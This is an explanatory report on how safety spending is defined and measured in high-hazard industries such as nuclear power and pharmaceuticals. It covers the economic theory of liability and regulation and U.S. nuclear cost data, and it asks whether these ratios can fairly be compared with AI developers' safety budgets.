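# How Much High-Hazard Industries Spend on Safety, and Whether Their Ratios Fit AI Developers

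## What counts as safety spending and how a share is calculated

High-hazard industries are those in which one failure can kill many people or cause losses far beyond the company at fault. They include nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, oil refining and spaceflight, as well as banking, because a failed bank can do financial damage on a similar scale. Safety spending is the money or staff time that goes to preventing, detecting or limiting harm from a product or operation. In these industries, it includes paying people to look for faults, testing products before sale, keeping records for regulators and installing backup systems. A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total, such as the year's operating cost.

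These shares now figure in arguments about artificial intelligence. Critics of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, say these companies spend far less on safety than the makers of reactors, aircraft or drugs. Some researchers want them to spend a third of their research budgets on it. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, states that safety investment in pharmaceuticals and nuclear power often exceeds investment in performance, but its summary gives no figures. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (mxschons, 2024), by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, estimates that quality and safety take 50–90% of drug research and development costs, while AI companies put low single-digit percentages into assurance.

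That drug estimate covers animal studies, failed drug candidates, manufacturing controls and clinical trials, although trials also test whether the drug works. mxschons puts the ratio of development to safety costs anywhere from 1:1 to 1:10, depending on the type of drug and the definitions used, and says the costs are hard to separate. The AI figure covers only safety testing, as a share of a total that is mostly the cost of training the model. The comparison may well be right about which share is larger, but the two percentages measure different things.

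### No line for safety

Ordinary company accounts have no line for safety, so even a complete set doesn't show what a company spent on it. American electricity utilities, for example, keep their books under a federal list of numbered accounts. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), accounts 517 to 532 cover the operation and maintenance of nuclear stations, with headings such as nuclear fuel, coolants and water, and maintenance of reactor plant equipment. Fuel has its own account, but safety costs are mixed with other expenses. A utility books health, safety, monitoring and decontamination work under "steam expenses", together with fuel handling and waste disposal. Plant security goes under "miscellaneous nuclear power expenses", along with first-aid supplies, safety equipment, stationery and snow removal. Property insurance and regulatory commission expenses go in the administrative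 accounts of the whole company.

Companies that have to report on safety mostly report injuries. The 2024 version of *Disclosure Requirement S1-14*, a European Union sustainability standard, as published by Better Regulation, requires companies to disclose how much of their workforce a safety management system covers and how many workers suffer injury, illness or death. Such figures are a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of major fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, because a refinery can have few falls and cuts and still be close to an explosion. Even for everyday worker safety, Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, found no standard indicators of how well individual organisations perform, and described voluntary reporting as selective and inconsistent.

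Managers often don't have these figures either. For *Perceptions of the cost implications of health and safety failures*, a report published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, researchers interviewed 283 managers, safety staff and workers' representatives in 129 organisations. About a quarter of the organisations had tried to measure what accidents cost them, and none had systematically measured the cost of work-related illness. Spending on prevention is harder to identify than the cost of an accident because it is mixed in with ordinary wages and equipment.

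China is an exception. Its Ministry of Finance's 2022 rules on work-safety funds (*企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法*) require firms in mining, chemicals, transport, power and other hazardous trades to set money aside for safety and account for it separately. Producers of dangerous goods set aside 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan of the previous year's revenue, and the rate falls in steps to 0.2% on revenue above 1 billion. A chemical company in this group with revenue of 2 billion yuan must therefore set aside about 9.4 million, or 0.47%, roughly a tenth of the 4.5% required of a company with revenue under 10 million. For power producers, including nuclear ones, the rate starts at 3% and also falls to 0.2%.

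Those percentages do not measure what Chinese firms spend on safety. The rules exclude the pay of a firm's own staff and the safety equipment that a new plant must have from the start, but include premiums for safety liability insurance. A firm can also spend less than it sets aside, though it must explain why to the authorities in writing if it uses under 60% of the year's amount.

### Four numerators

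The narrowest numerator is the cost of dedicated safety staff, the people with safety, compliance or quality in their job titles. They are easy to count, but this measure leaves out safety work done by other staff, such as an engineer who spends a third of the week checking a colleague's brake design.

Compliance cost is what a firm spends because a rule requires it, even if the spending doesn't make anything safer, as with a form that nobody reads. In guidance for officials who estimate these costs, the OECD (2014) includes staff time, overheads, equipment, materials, outside services and the effort of learning a new rule. It tells officials to leave out "business as usual" costs, which firms would have incurred anyway for commercial reasons. This can exclude most of the spending. For example, if an airline would inspect its engines without any law, the inspections are safety spending but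 not compliance cost. Officials can also misjudge what business as usual is. The OECD warns that firms that take part in consultations may have the best practices, and that treating them as typical understates what a rule will cost other firms.

Assurance is work that produces evidence of safety, such as tests, reviews, inspections and audits, as distinct from building safety into a system. It includes verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that the specification meets the real need). It also includes much of the work that leads up to certification, which is a regulator's formal finding that a design or product meets the required standards. Engineers and technicians outside the safety department do a lot of this work, so total spending on assurance can far exceed the department's payroll.

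The broadest numerator includes assurance plus all the design features and delays that exist for safety, such as a reactor's containment building, an aircraft's spare hydraulic system and the months a finished product waits for approval. To estimate what these add to costs, an analyst has to compare the actual product with a hypothetical one that the firm would have built if safety were no concern. Delay is also hard to measure because part of its cost is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. mxschons puts this cost of capital at 25–50% of each category of drug development cost, even though much of it is never recorded as a payment.

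The four numerators overlap. A safety officer who runs a legally required test counts toward all four, so adding them together would count the same work several times.

### Four denominators

Revenue is easy to find for listed companies, but it changes with prices. When electricity prices rise, a utility's safety share of revenue falls even if its safety spending stays the same. A company still working on its first product may have no revenue to divide by.

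Operating cost follows activity more closely, but one large expense, such as jet fuel or computing power, can shrink every other share. It also includes buildings and heavy equipment only through depreciation, if at all, so the safety share can leave out a feature that a firm paid for at construction.

The development budget suits companies that do most of their testing before they sell anything, but it omits later monitoring and maintenance, which in some industries go on for decades. Headcount doesn't rely on spending figures, and analysts can collect it from job records, but it counts a trainee inspector the same as a chief engineer and leaves out equipment.

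*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses another possible total, the number of AI companies' publications. Its author acknowledges that even an accurate count of papers may have only a doubtful connection to what people care about.

### One firm, sixteen shares

Suppose a company designs and builds cable cars for ski resorts. In one year it has 4,000 staff, revenue of $1,000 million and operating costs of $800 million, including a development budget of $200 million. The table gives invented figures for each numerator, showing the amount for the whole firm, the part within development, and the staff time in full-time equivalents. The last four columns show these figures as shares.

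| Numerator | Whole firm | In development | Full-time jobs | Share of revenue | Share of operating cost | Share of development budget | Share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety staff | $16m | $10m | 80 | 1.6% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Compliance cost | $30m | $20m | 150 | 3% | 3.8% | 10% | 3.8% |
| All assurance work | $88m | $70m | 400 | 8.8% | 11% | 35% | 10% |
| Assurance plus design features and delays | $200m | $130m | 700 | 20% | 25% | 65% | 17.5% |

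Every cell describes the same company, so a critic could truthfully report that it spends 1.6% on safety and its press office could truthfully report 65%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of numerator, but the denominator matters too. For example, assurance is 8.8% of revenue and 35% of the development budget.

The development column counts only the money that the firm spent within development. Dividing the company-wide $200 million by the $200 million development budget would wrongly suggest that 100% of development spending goes to safety. A subtler mistake is to compare cells that measure different things. Comparing the safety department's 2% of headcount at this company with the 65% for an identical rival would show a more than thirtyfold gap between two firms that behave in exactly the same way. Anyone comparing a percentage for AI with one for aviation should check for this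 mistake first.

### Average and marginal spending

The shares in the table are averages, meaning total safety spending divided by a total budget. A marginal share covers only the extra spending that comes with a change. Suppose the cable-car company spends another $40 million on a new model that reuses brakes it has already certified, and only $2 million of this goes to assurance. The marginal assurance share is 5%. The average share falls from 11% of operating cost to 10.7%, even though the company is no less careful than before.

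The share a company spends on safety is an average, so it doesn't show what the next dollar would buy. The company's first million may have paid for an emergency brake and its latest million for a fourth review of the same drawings. A company with a high share may therefore have little left worth buying, while a low share may reflect neglect or a product that is cheap to make safe. People who want AI developers to spend more are making a claim about what additional spending would achieve, and another industry's average is weak evidence for it.

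Rules also have marginal costs, which are the costs they add to what firms already pay. In an OECD example, 1,000 firms file four reports a year at $200 each, and a new rule raises the number to twelve. The firms' total yearly cost rises from $800,000 to $2.4 million, so the rule's marginal cost is $1.6 million a year.

The costing method can also change the result. Under what the OECD calls fully distributed costing, a machine that costs $100 an hour adds $100 to the compliance cost for every hour of required testing, and the cost of staff time includes part of the cost of rent and management. Incremental costing counts only the costs that rise in the short term because of the rule, so an hour on a machine that would otherwise be idle adds almost nothing. The OECD favours fully distributed costing where a rule requires substantial new activity, and incremental costing where firms can largely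 comply with their existing staff and equipment.

### Spending by regulators, insurers and customers

A company's safety share leaves out what others spend to keep its product safe. With cable cars, for example, government inspectors visit the factory, resorts check the cables every morning and train the attendants, and an insurer may send an engineer before it agrees to cover a lift. If one industry relies on public inspectors and another does the same checks in-house, their companies will report different shares for the same amount of safety work.

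Adding these sums together can count regulatory fees twice. Suppose the regulator spends $12 million a year on the cable-car company and recovers $9 million of it in fees. Those fees are already part of the company's $88 million of assurance, so only the remaining $3 million should be added. The OECD treats such fees as a transfer of the government's costs to industry, and advises officials to show the regulator's full cost and its net cost separately. If the resorts also spend $60 million on their own inspections, total assurance for the product is $151 million. The denominator must then include the resorts' and the regulator's costs too.

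Insurance premiums don't fit well into a measure of safety spending, because they mostly pay for harm after it has happened. They help prevent harm only through the insurer's inspections or discounts for better equipment.

### Kinds of evidence

There is no standard figure for safety spending, so researchers have used several kinds of records. Cost accounts show what firms actually spent, but accountants designed the categories for other purposes. Project cost studies track the cost of developing a reactor, aircraft, drug or piece of software. They can include the costs of design features and delay, but the analyst has to decide which costs to count as safety spending. Government budgets can show exactly what a state spent on safety research or inspection, but they usually contain nothing about company spending.

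Researchers can survey firms about their safety spending, but the OECD notes that firms struggle to break down their costs in detail when they have had no reason to collect such data. It adds that estimates built up task by task are almost always too low, because some working time belongs to no particular task. Job records cover far more employers than a survey can, but they classify people by occupation, so they count compliance officers but leave out the safety work engineers do as part of their jobs.

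Spending figures alone cannot show whether the money prevented anything. Statistical studies come closer by comparing firms or years to estimate what makes safety effort rise or fall and how accidents then change. Accident investigators can obtain internal budgets and memos that outsiders never see, and can sometimes trace a failed valve back to a spending cut. But they investigate only after something has gone wrong, so they rarely examine firms that made the same cut without having an accident.

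## Economic theory: what determines how much a firm spends on safety

Economists treat safety as something a firm buys until the next precaution would cost more than it saves. Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. If an accident would cost the firm L, the firm chooses x to minimise

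x + p(x)L

A firm that spends x on precautions has a total expected cost of x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss if one occurs. This total is lowest when −p′(x)L = 1, meaning that the last dollar spent on precautions reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If the firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, the level of spending that minimizes its own costs also minimizes the cost to society.

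A hypothetical company stores fuel at a depot near a town. With no precautions, the chance of an explosion is 8% a year, and an explosion would do $480 million of harm. Each $1 million of yearly safety spending halves the chance.

| Safety spending | Chance of explosion | Expected harm | Total cost if the owner pays for all harm | Total cost if the owner has only $60m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8% | $38.4m | $38.4m | $4.8m |
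| $1m | 4% | $19.2m | $20.2m | $3.4m |
| $2m | 2% | $9.6m | $11.6m | **$3.2m** |
| $3m | 1% | $4.8m | $7.8m | $3.6m |
| $4m | 0.5% | $2.4m | $6.4m | $4.3m |
| $5m | 0.25% | $1.2m | **$6.2m** | $5.2m |
| $6m | 0.125% | $0.6m | $6.6m | $6.1m |

An owner who must pay for all the harm spends $5 million on safety. The fifth million is worth spending because it cuts expected harm by $1.2 million, but a sixth would cut it by only $0.6 million.

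### Firms that cannot pay

The last column of the table is for a judgment-proof firm, one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. With $60 million in assets, the company loses $60 million in an explosion whether the damage is $60 million or $480 million, so it spends only $2 million on safety. An explosion is then eight times as likely as it would be at $5 million, and the town would bear most of the cost.

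Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, firms with more assets take more care and very poor firms take none. Such firms may also enter businesses that they should stay out of. If the depot earned $5 million a year before safety costs, the $60 million company would profit from running it, because its safety spending and expected damages come to $3.2 million. Society would lose, because the total cost is $6.2 million even with the best precautions.

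Courts can also judge the precautions themselves. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than it should have. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Under the Hand rule, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. When there is a series of possible precautions, PL has to mean the expected loss that the next one would prevent. The depot's owner would therefore be negligent to skip the fifth million of safety spending but not the sixth.

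A negligence rule can work even when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. If the depot's owner had $240 million in assets, half the possible harm, it would spend only $4 million on safety under strict liability. If a court required $5 million under a negligence rule, the owner would comply, because spending less would cost it at least $5.2 million, including expected damages. An owner with $60 million in assets would still spend less than the court required, because its safety spending and expected damages would total only $3.2 million.

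### Liability and regulation

A regulator can require precautions before anyone is hurt. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, compared such rules with liability and found that neither is always better. Liability leaves the decision to the firm, which knows its own risks, but the firm will take too little care if it can't pay for the harm or might never be sued. A regulator can require the same care from rich and poor firms. In the model, though, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

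An earlier version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), includes a numerical example. Each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires every party to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for a party that could cause $55,000 of harm. The table shows how the best standard changes with the parties' assets and the chance that victims sue.

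| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best standard when liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining regulation and liability works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a fairly low minimum because the more dangerous parties will exceed it for fear of lawsuits. In the third case, that fear is too weak to push anyone past the minimum, so liability adds nothing.

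This assumes that firms know their own risks. Shavell also considered a danger that the regulator understands better than firms do. If firms expect this danger to add $10,000 to the harm but it actually adds $20,000, the best minimum in the first case rises from $70 to $81.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) adds administrative cost to the comparison. Courts have an advantage here because they examine a firm's conduct only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check firms that may never have an accident. The paper still concludes that society should directly regulate activities with serious health or environmental hazards, because damages can exceed a firm's assets and victims may be unable to trace an illness to its source.

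### Insurance, customers and reputation

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive that a small firm lacks if the insurer can check the firm's precautions. If the $60 million company had to insure against the full $480 million and the insurer could check its precautions, a fair premium would equal the expected harm at each level of spending, and the company would spend $5 million on safety. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same however careful the company was, and the company would spend nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, draws the same distinction. Insurers can more easily verify that a plant has installed a safety device than judge how well it trains its operators, so premiums are likely to reward equipment more than training.

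Few judgment-proof firms would buy full cover voluntarily. Seven-eighths of the depot's premium would cover harm above $60 million, which the company would not have to pay for if it were uninsured.

Customers can also push firms to spend more. In Shavell's survey, if customers bear the risk themselves and can see how safe each firm is, they compare "full prices", the market price plus their expected accident losses. Firms then choose the best level of care even without liability. If customers know only the industry's average risk, a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one, and without liability no firm spends anything on safety. People who live beside a fuel depot have no such influence, because they aren't its customers.

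Reputation affects safety spending when customers learn something from an accident that they could not see before. L then includes the sales the firm would lose. If the $60 million company also stood to lose future profits worth another $60 million, it would spend $3 million on safety instead of $2 million. That is still less than $5 million, because a firm can't lose more than its whole value.

### Nuclear liability in the United States

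American nuclear power combines a cap on liability with a shared insurance pool. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly to encourage private investment in reactors, and has extended it to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, gives the current limits. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A surcharge of up to 5% can add about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total, including the site's own insurance, to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would decide whether to provide more relief.

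Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as industry self-insurance. An accident with $10 billion of covered damage would use up the $500 million policy and then cost owners $100 million per reactor. A company that owned only the failed reactor would pay 1% of the damage, the same as a company whose only reactor had no accident.

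That is a weak incentive by the standard of the basic model, though the company would also lose its reactor. NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for stabilising and decontaminating the site, so insurers would bear much of that cost too. Sharing liability among owners does let victims draw on far more money than one owner could probably pay, and it gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Claims so far have been much smaller than the limits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs. But because one owner would pay so little of the cost of a very large accident, Shavell's argument implies that reactor safety has to depend mainly on regulation.

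### How regulators set the required level

A regulator that compares costs with benefits must put a dollar value on preventing deaths as well as property damage. Regulators usually use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. In this made-up example, a $30 million rule is worth adopting if it prevents ten deaths but not if it prevents five. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that agencies should act where a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and should set performance goals instead of relying only on rigid technical standards.

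British law demands more than this. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes its reading of the phrase from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, as its guidance *ALARP "at a glance"* explains. A firm must adopt a precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

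There is no official formula for gross disproportion. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors put to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, costs could be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor was two where the risk was low and ten where it was high. At the fuel depot, the sixth million dollars of safety spending is 1.7 times what it saves, the eighth 6.7 times and the ninth 13.3 times. A factor of two would therefore require $6 million and a factor of ten $8 million, compared with $5 million under an ordinary cost-benefit test.

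Inspectors usually skip this arithmetic and compare a site with recognised good practice. HSE also accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may cost too much to be reasonably practicable. Two plants with similar hazards can therefore both comply while spending different amounts.

The required level can also change when the hazard has not. Many stakeholders told Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encourage excessive caution, which adds cost and delay. The government responded with nine principles for applying ALARP and similar tests, according to *Unlocking the future* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

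The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" and relying on fixed dose limits, as Frazin (2026) reports in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*. Supporters of the change say the principle is subjective and has led to overly conservative protections. Defenders of the principle say it makes plants do all they can to reduce exposure. If the requirement were dropped, a plant could let doses rise to the legal limit without penalty.

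### Why theory predicts no common ratio

In the basic model, the best safety share depends on how much harm an accident would do, how much it costs to reduce the risk, and how large the firm is. The next table changes one of these at a time for the fuel depot, assuming the owner can pay for all the harm.

| Case | Harm from an explosion | Cost of halving the risk | Revenue | Best safety spending | Share of revenue |
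|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original depot | $480m | $1m | $50m | $5m | 10% |
| Smaller hazard | $48m | $1m | $50m | $1m | 2% |
| Costlier precautions | $480m | $4m | $50m | $12m | 24% |
| Very costly precautions | $480m | $20m | $50m | $0 | 0% |
| Larger company | $480m | $1m | $500m | $5m | 1% |

Justified spending rises more slowly than the hazard. Here, ten times the harm justifies five times the spending, because each extra million prevents less harm than the one before. If halving the risk costs $4 million instead of $1 million, the owner should spend more than twice as much on safety and still accept a higher risk. If it costs $20 million, even the first halving costs more than the $19.2 million of harm it would prevent, so the best safety spending is zero. The depot would still cause $38.4 million of expected harm a year, and should close unless it is worth more than that.

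The larger company has the same depot and a lot of other business, so its best share is only 1% of revenue. The company with $60 million of assets and $50 million of revenue spends $2 million, or 4%, which is too little even though its share is four times as high. The statistical studies discussed later examine whether real firms behave as the model predicts, but even if they all did, their safety shares would differ widely.

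## Nuclear power: operating accounts and construction cost models

Owners of American nuclear plants record separately what they spend on equipment that a regulator requires. They pool these figures through EUCG, a benchmarking group, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes the averages. The institute's roughly 375 members include plant owners, reactor designers, fuel suppliers and labour unions, according to Korsnick's *Summary of Testimony* (2026), a statement to Congress by the institute's chief executive. The institute has an interest in showing that nuclear plants are cheap to run and that unnecessary rules hold them back.

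### What plants spend to meet regulations

In 2023, the average American nuclear plant spent $31.76 to generate a megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). Operating costs such as wages, security and maintenance took $19.38 of this, capital spending on new and replacement equipment took $7.06, and fuel took $5.32.

The industry spent $5.44 billion on capital that year, including $341 million, or about 6%, to meet regulatory requirements. At $7.06 per MWh, that capital spending implies an output of about 770 million MWh and a total generating cost of $24.5 billion, or $453 million for each of the 54 plants (many of which have more than one reactor). The regulatory spending was therefore about 1.4% of total generating cost.

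Both shares were unusually low in 2023. In 2023 dollars, regulatory capital spending rose from $786 million in 2006 to a peak of $2.52 billion in 2014. If plants generated about as much electricity in 2014 as in 2023, peak spending was 6% or 7% of generating cost.

Two events explain most of the rise. After the attacks of September 2001, owners spent heavily to protect plants against armed intruders. A year after the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required American plants to add emergency pumps and other equipment, monitor stored fuel more closely and improve their emergency vents. Spending on these upgrades peaked at $1.41 billion in 2015 and fell as owners completed the work.

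The pumps and fences are still in place, so the fall since then doesn't mean that plants are less well protected. Capital spending measures what owners added in a given year, and the institute's generating cost excludes depreciation, which would spread the cost of older equipment over its working life.

The $341 million is also a narrow measure of safety spending. It covers equipment that owners bought to comply with rules, but not the pay of guards, radiation specialists or instructors, which counts as an operating cost. It also excludes other capital projects that can make a plant safer, such as the new reactor vessel lids that many owners have installed to prepare for operation beyond 40 years.

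The institute's denominator also leaves out spent-fuel storage, property taxes, interest, returns to investors and the cost of managing market and operational risks. Regulatory equipment would therefore be an even smaller share of the full cost of owning a plant.

### The $60 million estimate

A much larger figure comes from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that argues for lighter regulation. The summary of its *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) puts the regulatory burden on the average plant at $60 million a year, but in the detailed calculation that figure is the high end of the estimate. The table compares each part of the estimate with the average plant's generating cost in 2023.

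| Part of the estimate | Yearly cost per plant | Share of 2023 generating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to the regulator | $20m | 4.4% |
| Capital spending to meet rules | $30m | 6.6% |
| Paperwork and other compliance | $10m | 2.2% |
| Total | $60m | 13.2% |

These shares mix different years and different numbers of plants. The think tank used data from about 2015 and counted 61 plants, while the generating cost is for 54 plants in 2023. The share is still 13% after correcting for both differences. In 2023 dollars, $60 million is about $75 million, and the average plant's generating cost in 2015 was about $566 million, assuming the same total output as in 2023.

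The fees in the 2017 estimate look too high, probably because of a labelling mistake. A table in the American Action Forum's *The Costs and Benefits of Nuclear Regulation*, published a year earlier, lists fees of $22 million per plant. The paper's text gives fees of about $14 million and reaches $22 million only by adding $8.6 million for paperwork and security wages. The 2017 estimate seems to treat the whole $22 million as fees and then add compliance costs again.

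The $8.6 million figure also has problems, because $4.2 million of it is for paperwork, some of which has nothing to do with running a plant. The $4.2 million comes from dividing $257 million in reporting costs by 61 plants. But state and local governments bear more than $78 million of costs under one requirement, and companies seeking approval for new reactor sites bear another $45 million. If the $257 million includes both, operating plants don't bear nearly half of it.

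The other $4.4 million is the wages of 5,190 security workers. This dollar figure is probably too low, since it leaves out benefits, overheads and contract guards. By some estimates, there are about 9,000 guards in total.

Of these costs, regulatory capital spending has changed the most. The think tank took its figure from the same industry data in 2015, when post-Fukushima spending was at its height and regulation accounted for 32% of all capital spending, up from 18.8% in 2008. By 2023, regulatory capital spending had fallen to about $6 million per plant. Adding the earlier estimates of $14 million for fees and $8.6 million for paperwork and security wages gives a total of about $29 million, or 6.4% of generating cost. This total is rough because the fees and wages are in older dollars.

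The 2017 paper's conclusion calls the yearly capital spending "regulatory liabilities", which makes it easy to confuse with a separate figure of $15.7 billion. That figure comes from the annual reports of 13 companies and is mostly the future cost of dismantling plants and storing spent fuel. The think tank gives an average of $219 million per plant and acknowledges that these costs probably cover the plants' lifetimes. They can't be expressed as a share of one year's generating cost, especially since that cost excludes spent-fuel storage.

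The American Action Forum also compared regulatory costs with profits. It assumed that regulation costs each plant $30 million, so the "regulatory tax" it calculated varies only with profit. The tax was 12% at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, which made a profit of about $245 million, and 1,287% at FitzPatrick in New York, which made $2.3 million.

Its evidence that regulation drives up operating costs is also weak. It counted words such as "shall" and "must" in NRC rules and found a correlation of about 0.9 with operating and maintenance costs. Both rose over the period, so they would correlate whether or not one caused the other.

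### Staff by function

Staff numbers include some of the safety work that the capital figures leave out. *Workforce Planning for New Nuclear Power Programmes* (2011), published by the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, gives median staffing for 43 functions at 67 plants in North America and western Europe. The table lists those that mainly concern safety, security or compliance. Radiation protection combines three of the agency's categories, and quality assurance and control combines two.

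| Function | One-reactor plant | Share of staff | Two-reactor plant | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 119 | 16.3% | 128 | 12.6% |
| Radiation protection | 29 | 4.0% | 42 | 4.2% |
| Quality assurance and control | 15 | 2.0% | 18 | 1.8% |
| Licensing | 7 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.9% |
| Nuclear safety review | 6 | 0.8% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Emergency preparedness | 5 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Fire protection and worker safety | 3 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.5% |
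| All of these | 184 | 25.1% | 213 | 21.0% |
| Whole plant | 732 | | 1,012 | |

About a quarter of the staff at a one-reactor plant work in these functions, but most of them are guards. Excluding security staff, the share is about 9% at a one-reactor plant and 8% at a two-reactor plant. Anyone comparing these figures with another industry's has to decide whether protection against attack counts as safety.

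The second reactor adds 280 jobs, only nine of them in security, because both reactors sit behind the same fence. The two-reactor plant therefore has a lower safety share, though nothing suggests it is less safe.

Like any count of dedicated safety staff, this one leaves out safety work by others, such as the maintenance crews who test emergency pumps. The IAEA puts specialists in accident probabilities under "technical engineering", along with engineers who do other work. Guards earn less than most nuclear workers, so security makes up a smaller share of the wage bill than of headcount.

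The IAEA warns that staffing varies widely between plants and that its sample covers only about 15% of the world's reactors. *Benchmarking Nuclear Plant Staffing*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports that staffing peaked at 1,500 or more workers per reactor in the 1970s and 1980s, when plants ran much less reliably than they do now. It also says a rise in worker fatigue incidents after 2000 may be a sign that some plants had cut too many staff. New guidelines limiting working hours took effect in 2009.

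### How construction costs rose

Safety costs are harder to isolate in construction, because many safety features are part of the plant itself. American plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241% more to build than their owners had planned. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines why costs rose, using five decades of data.

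They measured "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if a plant were built in a single night, and so leave out much of the cost of delay. For plants begun in the mid-1970s, interest made up about 65% of the total cost.

Across 107 American plants, overnight cost (construction cost excluding interest) per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design generally didn't lower costs, since the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs examined.

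To see which costs had risen, they took 61 cost accounts for a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor from a Department of Energy database. Each account covers a component or a service, such as the turbine or site supervision. Its contribution to the rise is

(increase in the cost of the account) ÷ (increase in the cost of the whole plant)

For example, if the cost of a plant rises from $100 million to $200 million and the cost of supervision rises from $10 million to $40 million, supervision accounts for 30% of the rise.

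Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and administration, accounted for 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The rest came from direct costs, which cover materials, equipment and installation labour.

Some of the extra engineers and supervisors were there because of safety rules, but the accounts don't show how many, so the 72% can't be treated as a safety share. In 1988, the database's compilers blamed the growing number of safety rules and standards, and how owners and designers reacted to them. They also cited inflexible quality requirements, designs that kept changing, too little time between engineering and construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

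### The containment building

For a closer look, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. For each part of the building, the direct cost per watt of plant capacity is

(V ÷ Q) × (f × p + w ÷ v)

V is the volume of that part and Q is the plant's electrical capacity. The material makes up a fraction f of the volume and has a price p. The last term is the cost of labour, where w is the hourly wage and v is the volume a worker installs per hour.

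Several of these variables changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Suppose the labour for a wall costs $100,000, and then wages double while workers install half as much per hour. The labour now costs $400,000. An analyst who changes wages first attributes $100,000 of the increase to wages and $200,000 to lower productivity. Changing productivity first reverses the amounts. The researchers avoided this problem by using logarithms, which give equal weight to equal proportional changes, so each change here contributes $150,000.

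From 1976 to 1987, the design of the containment building stayed the same, but the building became more expensive, mainly because workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. From 1987 to 2017, its cost rose mainly because of a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, which relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency. This design separates the steel shell from the concrete around it, so the shell had to be five times as thick to stand on its own.

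The researchers then used engineering knowledge, patents and journal papers to sort these changes by their likely causes. They attributed about 30% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 to research and development, including the new design, and another 30% to safety-related interference with construction, such as inspections and quality checks that slowed the work. They attributed most of the remaining 40% to "worsening despite doing", their term for a decline in performance with other causes, such as low morale and missing tools.

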